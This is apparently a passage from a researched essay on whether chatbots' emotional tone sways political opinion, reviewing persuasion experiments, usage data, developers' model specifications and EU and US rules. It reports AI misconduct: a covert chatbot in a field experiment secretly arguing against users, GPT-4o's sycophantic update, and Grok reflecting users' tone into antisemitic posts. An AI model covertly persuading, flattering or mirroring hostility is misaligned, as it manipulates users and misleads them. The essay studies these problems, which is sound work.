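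An experiment with 12,600 people is large but feasible, since Hackenburg and colleagues recruited six times as many for their work on 707 issues. With 6,300 people per tone, the 95% interval would extend only about 0.5 points on either side of the estimate, compared with about 3 points in the climate study. Even a result close to zero would be useful, because it would rule out an average effect of one point or more for the replies tested.

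## Whether effects found in experiments appear in ordinary use

Even a well-designed experiment on tone would ask people to read a reply about a policy that researchers chose. Ordinary users choose their own questions, most of which aren't about politics, and can stop reading at any time. A field experiment in November 2026 showed how much these differences can matter.

### Eight weeks with a chatbot that argued covertly

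In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group used a chatbot that, without telling them, argued against each person's existing view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third used an unmodified chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

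Eight weeks of covert arguing moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a question with two possible answers, the changes were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. If policy support has a standard deviation of 25 points on a 0 to 100 scale, the two effects would be about 0.9 and 9 points.

The covert effect may be zero. If the three groups were equal in size and people's opinions before and after had a correlation of 0.8, the 95% interval would extend about 0.05 standard deviations on either side of the estimate. That interval would include both zero and an effect of 2 points.

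Kalla explains the gap between the two effects by pointing out that a chatbot can't force people into an openly persuasive conversation. Judging from records of real conversations, the covert chatbot would rarely have had a chance to persuade. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 4.30 million conversations from three public collections. In the largest, WildChat, 3.3% of conversations touched on politics, and 18.7% of those, or about one in 160 of all conversations, were about policy or legislation. At that rate, someone who talks to a chatbot five times a day would have 280 conversations in eight weeks, fewer than two of them about any policy or law.

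Many of Kalla's participants may therefore never have mentioned the policy. If one person in ten had a conversation as persuasive as the open one and the rest had none, the average effect would be 0.036 standard deviations, almost exactly what the experiment found. But a small effect on every participant could produce the same average.

There are also good reasons to expect nudges to be weak. A chatbot helping with a budget can slip in an argument or two, but it can't deliver 25 facts about tax without the user noticing. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views new study finds* reports that the researchers who ran the experiments on 707 issues thought long, fact-filled conversations, which persuade best, might be the hardest to bring about in real life. The effects of early nudges may also have faded by the time later ones occur, since only 36% to 42% of a conversation's effect remained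 after a month in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments.

The open conversation had about ten times the effect of the covert chatbot, even though Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that a chatbot persuades people less when they know it is trying to persuade them. Having people's full attention therefore seems to matter much more than hiding the attempt.

Kalla also worked on *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, which found that AI models persuade people more than standard campaign advertisements do. The two results are compatible because the earlier experiments measured the effect of having a persuasive conversation, while the field experiment also took into account how seldom people have one.

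### What the field experiment implies about tone

Kalla varied the chatbot's arguments but not their tone. The result is still relevant to tone if tone works by making arguments more or less convincing. Suppose that an indignant argument moves opinion by 9 points and a calm one by 8, an increase of one eighth. The same proportional increase would add about 0.1 points to the covert chatbot's 0.9-point effect, which is far too little for anyone to notice.

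But tone might also affect policy preferences through mood, even when the conversation isn't about policy. If a chatbot were gloomy even when fixing a spreadsheet or suggesting a recipe, its users might judge whatever they thought about next a little more harshly, including rent control. The field experiment doesn't test this. The effect would probably be brief, though, and most people don't form an opinion on rent control within minutes of using a chatbot for an unrelated task.

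The covert chatbot also always argued against the user, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a model agrees with someone who is already angry. The user's anger gives an agreeable model an immediate opening. We also don't know whether eight weeks of agreement would make people more willing to sign a petition or complain to the council.

### When users bring up politics

Across all three collections, Zu found political content in 3.9% of conversations. The share was 18.7% among conversations that users had chosen to share through public links. None of these figures describes AI users in general, because the data covers only people who agreed to publish their conversations or used a site that published them. The definition of politics was also broad enough to include help with an official form.

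About 65% of political messages asked for information or an explanation, and 25% asked for help with writing or a document. Only 9.4% expressed an opinion or made an argument. A tenant asking what rent control is would therefore be much more typical than one angrily calling the council corrupt. The typical user expresses little emotion, so the facts in a reply probably matter more than whether it mirrors the user's feelings.

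Emotional conversations become more common at certain moments. Zu compared messages sent just before and just after the Associated Press declared Donald Trump the winner of the 2024 presidential election. Political messages from American users became more emotional, more opinionated and more extreme, while those from other countries showed no similar change. An average taken over eight ordinary weeks could therefore miss such changes in the days after an election or a terrorist attack, when a model's response to anger would matter most.

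Long conversations are also more likely to be political. In WildChat, politics came up in 2.6% of conversations with a single user message and in 12.4% of those with at least eleven. This matters because most of the sycophancy that Pulipaka and colleagues found in the models they tested appeared after the first reply.

Estimates of how many people use chatbots for politics vary with the survey question. Pew Research Center found in February 2026 that 13% of American adults get news from chatbots. CITP Blog cites surveys in which between 8% and 40% of respondents had used AI for information about elections. It also cites a survey in which 65% of respondents said they at least sometimes saw AI summaries in search results, so some people read AI-written political text without opening a chatbot.

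### Distrust and memory

People in experiments usually have no reason to distrust the chatbot. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, ChatGPT was worse at correcting people's economic misconceptions when they were warned that it was biased against their party. The six misconceptions included the belief that rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing.

Without any warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The strongest warning said that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the other party and showed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with one of that party's politicians. With that warning, agreement fell by 0.86 points, which is 28% less (95% interval 16% to 40%), and the share of people who completely gave up the misconception was 22.1% instead of 34.4%. A general caution that AI systems can be biased made no detectable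 difference.

People who saw the strongest warning wrote more and argued more than the control group, but they had to complete three rounds of conversation. A suspicious user at home can close the window, so the loss in ordinary use could be larger than 28%. On the other hand, many Americans had heard politicians call chatbots biased before the experiment began, so the control group's 1.20 points already reflect some distrust.

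The experiment provides little evidence about the effect of tone itself, because the researchers told ChatGPT to choose whatever arguments, tone and style would persuade best and didn't compare one tone with another.

Ordinary use also differs from most experiments because a chatbot may remember earlier conversations, whereas in most experiments every conversation starts afresh. In the Princeton audit, carried out in five states with competitive Senate races, memory moved ChatGPT's answers slightly towards the user's party. According to CITP Blog, turning memory on changed an answer's slant by about 0.1 points more on a seven-point scale than repeating the question did, and it did not substantially change the answers' sources or tone.

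This is some evidence that ChatGPT doesn't adopt an angrier or warmer tone just because it remembers a user's politics. But political scientists chose the questions, and their examples are calm, such as where Ohio's Senate candidates stand on corporate corruption. An angry user might phrase that question differently and get a different tone in return. The audit also didn't measure users' opinions, so we don't know whether the slant in the answers changed anyone's mind.

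### Small effects and many users

Some people argue that even a tiny effect matters when it reaches enough users. According to VCU News, a university news site, small imbalances in how a chatbot presents information can nudge political attitudes while the chatbot still sounds neutral. It adds that whoever controls a widely used chatbot could shape public debate in ways that citizens would find hard to contest. Zu cites OpenAI's figures for July 2025, when ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users and 18 billion messages a week. If one message in a hundred were political, that would be 180 million a week.

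The opposing argument is that models match their tone to each user's views. A model that sounds indignant about landlords to one person and about regulation to another pushes them in opposite directions. These effects cancel out on average, although people on each side may become more certain of their views.

Suppose 10 million people ask chatbots about rent control. Half support it, rating it 70 out of 100 on average, and half oppose it, rating it 30 on average. The table shows what would happen if the chatbots' tone moved everyone's rating by half a point.

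| Effect of tone | Supporters' average | Opponents' average | Overall average | Gap between the sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 30 | 50 | 40 |
| Everyone moves towards supporting rent control | 70.5 | 30.5 | 50.5 | 40 |
| Everyone moves further towards their own side | 70.5 | 29.5 | 50 | 41 |

If 50,000 of the opponents were less than half a point from the middle of the scale, a shift towards support would turn them into supporters, which could decide a close referendum. If everyone moved towards their own side instead, nobody would switch and the overall average would stay at 50, but the two sides would be slightly further apart.

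A change of tone can reach all of a model's users at once, as the sycophantic update to GPT-4o did, but it is less clear how it would push them all in the same direction on a policy. Anger at a rent increase could move opinion on rent control either way, depending on whom people blame. Leaving out studies that find rent control reduces construction would have a much more predictable effect. The argument from scale is therefore stronger for slanted facts than for tone.

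The argument that tone follows the user has better support, though most of the evidence is about chatbots agreeing with users, not about their tone. ChatGPT's memory feature moved its answers towards users' own parties, and sycophantic chatbots have made people's attitudes more extreme in experiments. Neither result shows that tone alone would widen the gap in the table. Both arguments also depend on tone having some effect in ordinary use, and nobody has yet measured one.

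### Why persuasion is hard to see outside experiments

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that if AI were as persuasive in real life as in experiments, we should see the results by now. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements before the 2026 midterms, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of that. Yet Democrats beat their polls by about four points in key races. Covert foreign campaigns that used ChatGPT have also done badly. In OpenAI's first report on them, none of the five scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread.

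Tadepalli thinks experiments make persuasion easy because participants volunteer their attention and treat the AI as a trusted source. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, similarly note that most research on AI persuasion studies people who can't choose whether to see the message. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that persuading people is easy compared with getting their attention.

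The election result is weak evidence because polls can be wrong for many reasons and Republicans might have done even worse without the advertisements. The failed foreign campaigns are stronger evidence, but they mostly show that few people read the posts. Someone who asks a chatbot about rent control has already given it their attention, so we can't learn much from either example about how the tone of its reply affects them.

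Kalla's field experiment is stronger evidence for the sceptics' view than anything from the election, because its participants were already using the chatbot and eight weeks of argument still had hardly any effect.

People who worry about tone can reply that a small effect would be almost impossible to see. To detect the extra 0.1 points in the earlier example, researchers would need about 350,000 people per tone, even if they had asked everyone's opinion beforehand. Records of ordinary use can't replace such an experiment. According to *Long-term Measurements* (2026), companies own much of this data, and it shows how people really behave but wasn't designed to reveal cause and effect. If angry users get angrier replies and also hold more extreme opinions, researchers can't tell from the records whether the replies contributed to those opinions.

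This reply explains why nobody has seen an effect of tone, but it gives no reason to believe there is one. An effect of 0.1 points would also matter little to any one user, so the case for worrying about it depends on the argument from scale, which is weak for tone.

A large effect confined to a few users is a more serious possibility. If tone moved one user in a thousand by 20 points, the average would change by only 0.02 points. To look for such an effect, it would be better to study people who are already angry, over several weeks and around events such as elections, than to keep enlarging a sample of all users. A developer with hundreds of millions of users could easily recruit enough people and ask for their consent first, which Facebook did not do in its 2012 experiment.

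## Whether developers' rules should govern emotional tone

Developers have to decide how to handle tone before such an experiment is done, because every reply their models write already has a tone. Some publish model specifications with rules on honesty, flattery and political balance, and these rules affect tone even where they don't mention it. The case for adding rules specific to tone depends partly on how much the existing ones cover.

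### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI has moved away from rules about style. The February 2025 version of its Model Spec gave models a warm and empathetic default style. OpenAI's announcement of that version, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, also ruled out steering users with an agenda. The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown-up mode* quotes the Spec's passage on sycophancy, which says models should behave like "a firm sounding board" rather than a sponge that hands out praise.

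The rule that best fits the angry tenant is in the 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025). It allowed a model to empathize with a user's reasons for holding a view but prohibited sycophancy. The model couldn't change its position just to agree with the user, and the facts in its answer couldn't depend on how the user had phrased the question.

OpenAI rewrote its AI rulebook on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the new version drops most of the style rules. Under the new version, a model can take a side when a user asks it to, but otherwise it should approach questions objectively. It also shouldn't tailor its answers to what people want to hear.

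Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found that the sections "Love humanity" and "Be curious" are gone, along with a reference to kindness. Mowshowitz considers this a mistake, because loving humanity isn't a matter of style. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI makes the general argument that models need to use good judgement in situations that no instruction covers.

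The remaining values still affect tone. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following social norms. A breezy reply to someone facing eviction would do neither, even if it were accurate.

OpenAI also gives the example, quoted by Mowshowitz, of a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can point this out, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what the user will decide as a decision the user has made. If the tenant wanted help with a furious post about the council, the model could suggest waiting a day, but it couldn't tone the post down without telling them.

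### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, allows Claude to appeal to people's emotions to change their minds if the appeal is "accurate and relevant". The document also prohibits Claude from using techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases.

Anthropic defines manipulation as influencing people through illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency. Its rule of thumb is that something is probably wrong if Claude wouldn't be comfortable telling people how it is trying to influence them, or expects them to be upset when they find out. A model could admit "I sound concerned because a housing shortage hurts people" without weakening its case, but it would be harder to admit "I added exclamation marks to make you angry at the council."

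True statements can also break the honesty rules, because Anthropic counts selective emphasis and misleading framing as deception. But Anthropic allows Claude to be kind in choosing what to emphasize. If someone's pet died of a preventable illness and they ask whether they could have done something differently, Claude shouldn't claim nothing would have helped. It can say that things are clearer in hindsight and that their grief reflects how much they cared.

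On politics, Anthropic wants its models to give balanced information, avoid unsolicited opinions and, where possible, use neutral words instead of politically loaded ones. The preference for neutral words comes close to a rule about tone, because a word like "slumlord" expresses contempt as well as a position. Anthropic also rules out deliberately vague answers meant to placate people. Several models gave angry users answers like these in Li and colleagues' experiment.

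Many of these rules are defaults. A company that builds a debate practice app on Claude can turn off balanced perspectives, and a user can ask for swearing or brutal feedback. The rules also don't guarantee how a model will behave. On its *Claude's Constitution* page, Anthropic calls the document the final authority on Claude's character but acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to it. OpenAI says its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Model Spec.

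### Other developers

Google's guidance for its Gemini app is to give a range of views on contested political subjects unless the user wants a particular one. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said it wanted the model to respond to different viewpoints without passing judgement. Both statements are mainly about stance. In *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) point out that developers have had little independent guidance on writing specifications, and describe eight open problems.

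xAI has shown how an instruction about tone can go wrong. In July 2025 its chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages on the social network X, some of them praising Hitler. xAI blamed several lines in Grok's instructions, including one that told it to understand the tone of a post and reflect it in the reply. Another line told Grok not to worry about offending people who are politically correct, so emotional mirroring wasn't the only cause. But xAI concluded that the instructions had led Grok to reinforce whatever leanings users had already shown, including hate speech.

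### What the law covers

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans certain uses of AI, including subliminal techniques and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" that materially distort people's behaviour (quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*). Because a technique can be manipulative without being deceptive, the ban could in principle apply to tone even when every claim is true. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) give a similar example, in which an AI system uses background sounds or images to make people so anxious that their behaviour causes significant harm.

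The requirement of significant harm excludes almost everything this subject covers. The law firm Paul, Weiss writes in *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* that the harm must be reasonably likely and that the main concern is covert influence. An exclamation mark is hardly covert influence, and a one-point rise in opposition to rent control is very unlikely to count as significant harm. The Commission's guidelines also treat open persuasion as lawful, even when it appeals to emotion, as long as people get accurate information and can choose freely. Another law firm, DLA Piper (2025), lists the elements a practice must have before a ban applies.

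A related ban covers AI that exploits people's age, disability, or social or economic situation, but it doesn't list anger. A chatbot that frightened elderly tenants into giving up their leases might well break this rule, but a court would give more weight to the loss of their homes than to the chatbot's tone.

US federal rules on political neutrality apply only to language models the government buys. Executive Order 14319, which President Donald Trump signed in July 2025, tells agencies to buy only models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers, unless users ask for those judgements or can readily see them. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies how to write these principles into contracts.

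An agency could argue that a model sounding indignant only about one party's policies is expressing a partisan judgement, even if its facts are correct. A model that sounded equally indignant about both parties' policies would probably comply. Neither the order nor Article 5 is likely to affect the tone of an ordinary answer about rent control, so that tone is up to developers.

### Requiring a neutral tone on contested policy

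A chatbot that answers millions of people is in some ways more like a public service than a friend. Reference librarians use an even voice when they help people research policies that the librarians themselves detest. Anthropic similarly asks Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions, as most professionals who deal with the public do. An indignant tone can convey an opinion without stating it, so a rule against unsolicited opinions is incomplete unless it also covers tone.

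Users also lose little under this rule if facts account for most of the persuasion, since a neutral reply can contain all of them. The rule protects against a risk that nobody has measured well, because the experiments on tone are too imprecise to rule out an effect of two or three points. A developer doesn't need proof of harm to give up an emotional tone that has so little value to users.

If developers require a neutral tone on contested policies, someone has to decide which policies are contested, and neutral words don't always exist. American immigration law uses "alien", which many people find hostile, while others consider "undocumented" a euphemism. "People without legal status" is a reasonable compromise, but some readers will still object to it.

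A strict rule on emotional tone could make models cold, as Gemini 3.8 Flash became when Pulipaka and colleagues told it to prioritize accuracy. The rule works better if it limits only the emotion a model expresses about a policy. The model could then still say "I'm sorry about your rent," which takes no position on rent control.

### Adding no rule about tone

Other rules already cover the most objectionable uses of tone. An alarmed reply that exaggerates a danger breaks a rule on honesty, an indignant one that leaves out inconvenient studies breaks a rule on selective emphasis, and a sympathetic one that endorses an accusation to please the user breaks a rule against sycophancy. The remaining replies are true, balanced and a little heated, and it's hard to say whom they harm.

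The research offers a good deal of support for leaving emotional tone out of developers' rules. In Rathje and colleagues' experiments, one-sided facts did the most to make attitudes more extreme, and no experiment has isolated an effect of tone on policy opinions. A rule about tone could also have side effects. Ibrahim and colleagues found that models trained to be warm made more errors, while models trained to be cold did not, so this is a stronger argument against requiring warmth than against requiring neutrality.

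General rules leave a lot to interpretation. OpenAI's rule against sycophancy was about two months old when the company released the GPT-4o update that fueled users' anger. A more specific rule might have prompted someone to test how the model responded to angry users. It might also have made no difference, because a company can overlook a specific rule as easily as a general one.

### Allowing emotion where it fits the facts

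A developer could also allow a model to express emotion when the emotion is justified by the facts and relevant to the user's question. Anthropic's phrase "accurate and relevant" roughly describes this standard, which relies on a distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation.

In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed and colleagues (2024) distinguish between rational persuasion and manipulation by AI. Rational persuasion relies on relevant facts, sound reasons and other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information.

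They also distinguish between harm from the outcome of persuasion and harm from the process. If a chatbot gets a man to take a useful vaccine by exploiting his fear of embarrassment, the outcome is good but the process still wrongs him. This distinction matters for tone because the evidence that tone changes opinions is weak. That is a strong reason against a rule meant only to prevent bad outcomes, but someone who objects to the process could still want one.

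Emotional appeals don't fall neatly on either side of the distinction. They all count as manipulation if emotion is the opposite of reason, but many philosophers reject that view because an emotion can be a correct or incorrect response to a situation. In *The Moralistic Fallacy* (2000), Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson call an emotion *fitting* when its object has the feature the emotion presents it as having. Fear fits a dangerous dog but not a harmless one. An emotion can also be the right kind but the wrong strength, like terror at a small risk.

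Robert Noggle argues in *Manipulative Actions* (1996) that to manipulate people is to try to move their beliefs, desires or emotions away from what the manipulator thinks they should ideally be. Frightening someone about a real danger is therefore manipulation only if it makes them more afraid than the danger warrants.

The indignant reply about rent control includes the line "Reading this research is maddening." Anger implies that somebody did wrong, and a fall in construction in 11 of 16 studies doesn't show that anyone did. The line therefore fails the test, although mild concern would pass. If the council had hidden the studies before a vote, anger at the council could be fitting. But it would still fail the relevance requirement, because it wouldn't help a user who had only asked what happens to rents in uncontrolled homes.

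A rule that lets a model express fitting emotion has an advantage over a neutral-tone rule. In *The Aptness of Anger* (2018), Amia Srinivasan argues that anger can be a fitting response to injustice even when it makes things worse for the angry person. Telling victims to calm down because anger is counterproductive asks them to give up a response they are right to have. Under this rule, a model can acknowledge that someone has been wronged and mention that a furious letter may not work, without implying that the anger is unjustified.

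A rule that emotion should fit the situation is hard to apply because people who disagree about a policy often disagree about who has done wrong. Whether anger at a rent increase is fitting depends on whether the landlord acted unfairly, and people's views on that overlap heavily with their views on rent control. A model that decides whose anger is fitting therefore takes a political position. It should hold back in such cases, which makes its reply much like one written under a neutral-tone rule. The two rules differ mainly when almost everyone agrees about who did wrong, as when a building collapses because its owner ignored safety warnings.

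### Letting users choose

Adults choose newspapers with very different tones, and it isn't obvious why a developer should choose an AI's tone for them. Shi and colleagues' experiment suggests that sympathy from an AI works best for people who want it. A tone users asked for also isn't covert, so it easily passes Anthropic's rule of thumb about manipulation.

Current specifications already do this in part. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Mowshowitz's analysis of the February 2025 version, reports that the rules on objectivity and sycophancy were at "user level", which means users can explicitly override them. OpenAI also accepts limits on its own influence, committing in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) not to use system messages to compromise ChatGPT's objectivity.

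Furious users may choose an AI tone that keeps them furious, because validation is enjoyable. Letting users choose the tone in advance would reduce this problem. A tenant, for example, could pick "calm" or "blunt" on an ordinary day, not just after an upsetting letter from the landlord.

The choice also has to be limited to tone, the same condition that OpenAI's evaluation of political bias sets for mirroring. Ibrahim and colleagues' results suggest that changing tone alone is difficult. Developers should test each setting to make sure that answers in the "warm" one still include studies the user won't like.

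Organizations that build products on a model complicate the matter, because they can choose its emotional tone on their users' behalf. A tenants' union might want a chatbot that sounds angry about rents. That seems acceptable if the union's name is on it, but less so if it looks like a neutral housing adviser.

### Whether a flat tone takes sides

Some people will object that there is no neutral way to describe suffering. If a chatbot reports the deaths of 30 people in an overcrowded detention centre in the same tone as a change to parking fees, readers could take the flat tone to mean that the deaths don't matter much. A rule requiring that tone would then favour whoever ran the centre.

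This objection is partly right. People judge tone against what they expect, and they expect some gravity when someone has died. But they also recognize conventions, and few viewers take a newsreader's even voice as a sign of indifference. Chatbot users could learn to interpret an even tone the same way.

The more serious problem is inconsistent tone. A model that wrote gravely about people killed by police and flatly about police officers killed on duty would favor one side, even if each answer seemed fine by itself. A developer can check for this by comparing answers about similar events that matter to opposite sides.

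A stronger form of the objection is that even a consistently flat tone helps preserve the status quo, because people need to feel that something is wrong before they try to change it. The petition experiments lend this some support, since the emotional prompt produced at least as many signatures as the facts about the issue did. But supporters of existing policies also appeal to emotion. Defenders of strict border controls, for example, often talk about victims of crime, and a flat tone weakens that appeal too.

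Still, a neutral-tone rule should never lead a model to leave out the suffering. "Thirty people died, and an inspector had warned about overcrowding in March" is calm and gives readers the facts that could make them angry. "There were issues with capacity" is no calmer, and it omits both the deaths and the warning.

### Rules that are hard to measure

Compliance with a tone rule is hard to measure because automated graders make many mistakes about tone, and the mistakes matter more when violations are rare. Suppose that 2% of a model's replies on policy break the rule, and that a grader flags 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the replies that comply. Out of 10,000 replies, it would correctly flag 180 and wrongly flag 490. Nearly three-quarters of the flagged replies would comply with the rule, so a regulator couldn't fairly fine a company based on the grader's flags.

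A developer could still use the same grader to detect a bad update. If an update raised the share of replies that break the rule from 2% to 10%, the share of flagged replies would rise from 6.7% to 13.5%. The developer could then delay the release and have people read some of the flagged replies, without relying on the grader's label for any single reply. This assumes that the grader's error rates stay the same, which the developer would have to check.

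The objection that emotional tone can't be measured exactly is much stronger against laws than against developers' specifications. Developers adopt other rules that they can't measure exactly, such as OpenAI's instruction to act with care. Anthropic says its constitution plays a crucial role in training, so a rule there can influence Claude's behaviour even without a precise test.

Some rules about tone are harder to check than others. If the rule is to use the tone the user chooses, a grader needs to know only which tone the user asked for and whether the reply has it. If the rule is to stay neutral, the grader has to recognize emotion about a policy. If the rule is that emotion should fit the facts, the grader must also know the facts and decide how much emotion they justify, and graders with different politics will often disagree about that. This last rule would need examples of difficult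 cases more than most, but Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's Model Spec have obvious answers and don't help with such cases.

### A furious question about an immigration raid

Suppose an American user writes:

> Immigration agents raided the warehouse where my brother-in-law works and took a dozen people away in handcuffs. It's a disgrace. Are they even allowed to do that?

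The user has asked about the law, and the legal part of the reply should be the same under every rule:

> Agents don't need a warrant to enter the parts of a business that are open to the public. To enter the rest, they generally need the employer's consent or a warrant signed by a judge. They can arrest someone without a warrant if they have reason to believe that the person is in the country unlawfully and is likely to escape before they can get one. Anyone they question can stay silent and ask for a lawyer.

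The user may not like the third sentence, because it means the arrests could have been legal. A sycophantic model would leave it out. The four rules differ in what they allow around this paragraph.

| Rule | How the reply might open | What the rule would exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral tone on contested policy | "I'm sorry your family is going through this. It depends on where the agents went and what warrant they had." | "These raids are horrifying." |
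| No rule about tone | Either of the sentences in the row above, or no sympathy at all | "No, the raid was illegal", if the model doesn't know that |
| Emotion that fits the facts | "That's frightening for your family. If the agents took your brother-in-law, try to find him a lawyer today." | "It is a disgrace", before the model knows what the agents did |
| User's choice | "Infuriating. Here's what they can and can't do", if the user has asked for an angry tone | Changing the legal answer to match the tone |

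Without a rule about tone, the tone of the reply would depend on the model's training. Most models would probably be sympathetic and calm by default. But if an update made the model call such raids horrifying, the developer would have no grounds to object as long as the model described the law accurately and didn't manipulate the user.

The urgency in the reply with fitting emotion is useful because the authorities can move detainees to another state, where relatives may find it harder to reach them. A neutral-tone rule also allows the advice to find a lawyer quickly, since finding a lawyer isn't a contested policy.

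The rules diverge more if the user then writes that the agents broke down a locked office door without a warrant and injured a man who wasn't resisting. Under the fit rule, the model could reply, "If that's what happened, it's serious, and you have good reason to be angry." Many people who support immigration raids would agree. Under a neutral-tone rule, the model would say that the entry and the use of force may have been unlawful and explain how to make a complaint. This reply is equally informative, but the user might find it evasive. In both cases the model has heard only one side, so the "if" is essential.

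Suppose a different user is furious because protesters blocked the agents' vans, and asks whether that is allowed. The model should explain that people can protest and film in public but can't forcibly obstruct federal officers. If it told the first user that the situation was frightening but lectured the second on the right to protest, it would treat them unequally. The neutral-tone rule makes this easy to avoid. Under the fit rule, the model has to find something in the second user's account that justifies concern, such as an injured officer, and say nothing sympathetic about the arrests if the user gives it no such fact. A user who has chosen an angry tone would get one in either case, and two neighbours with opposite views of the raid could each think the chatbot was on their side.
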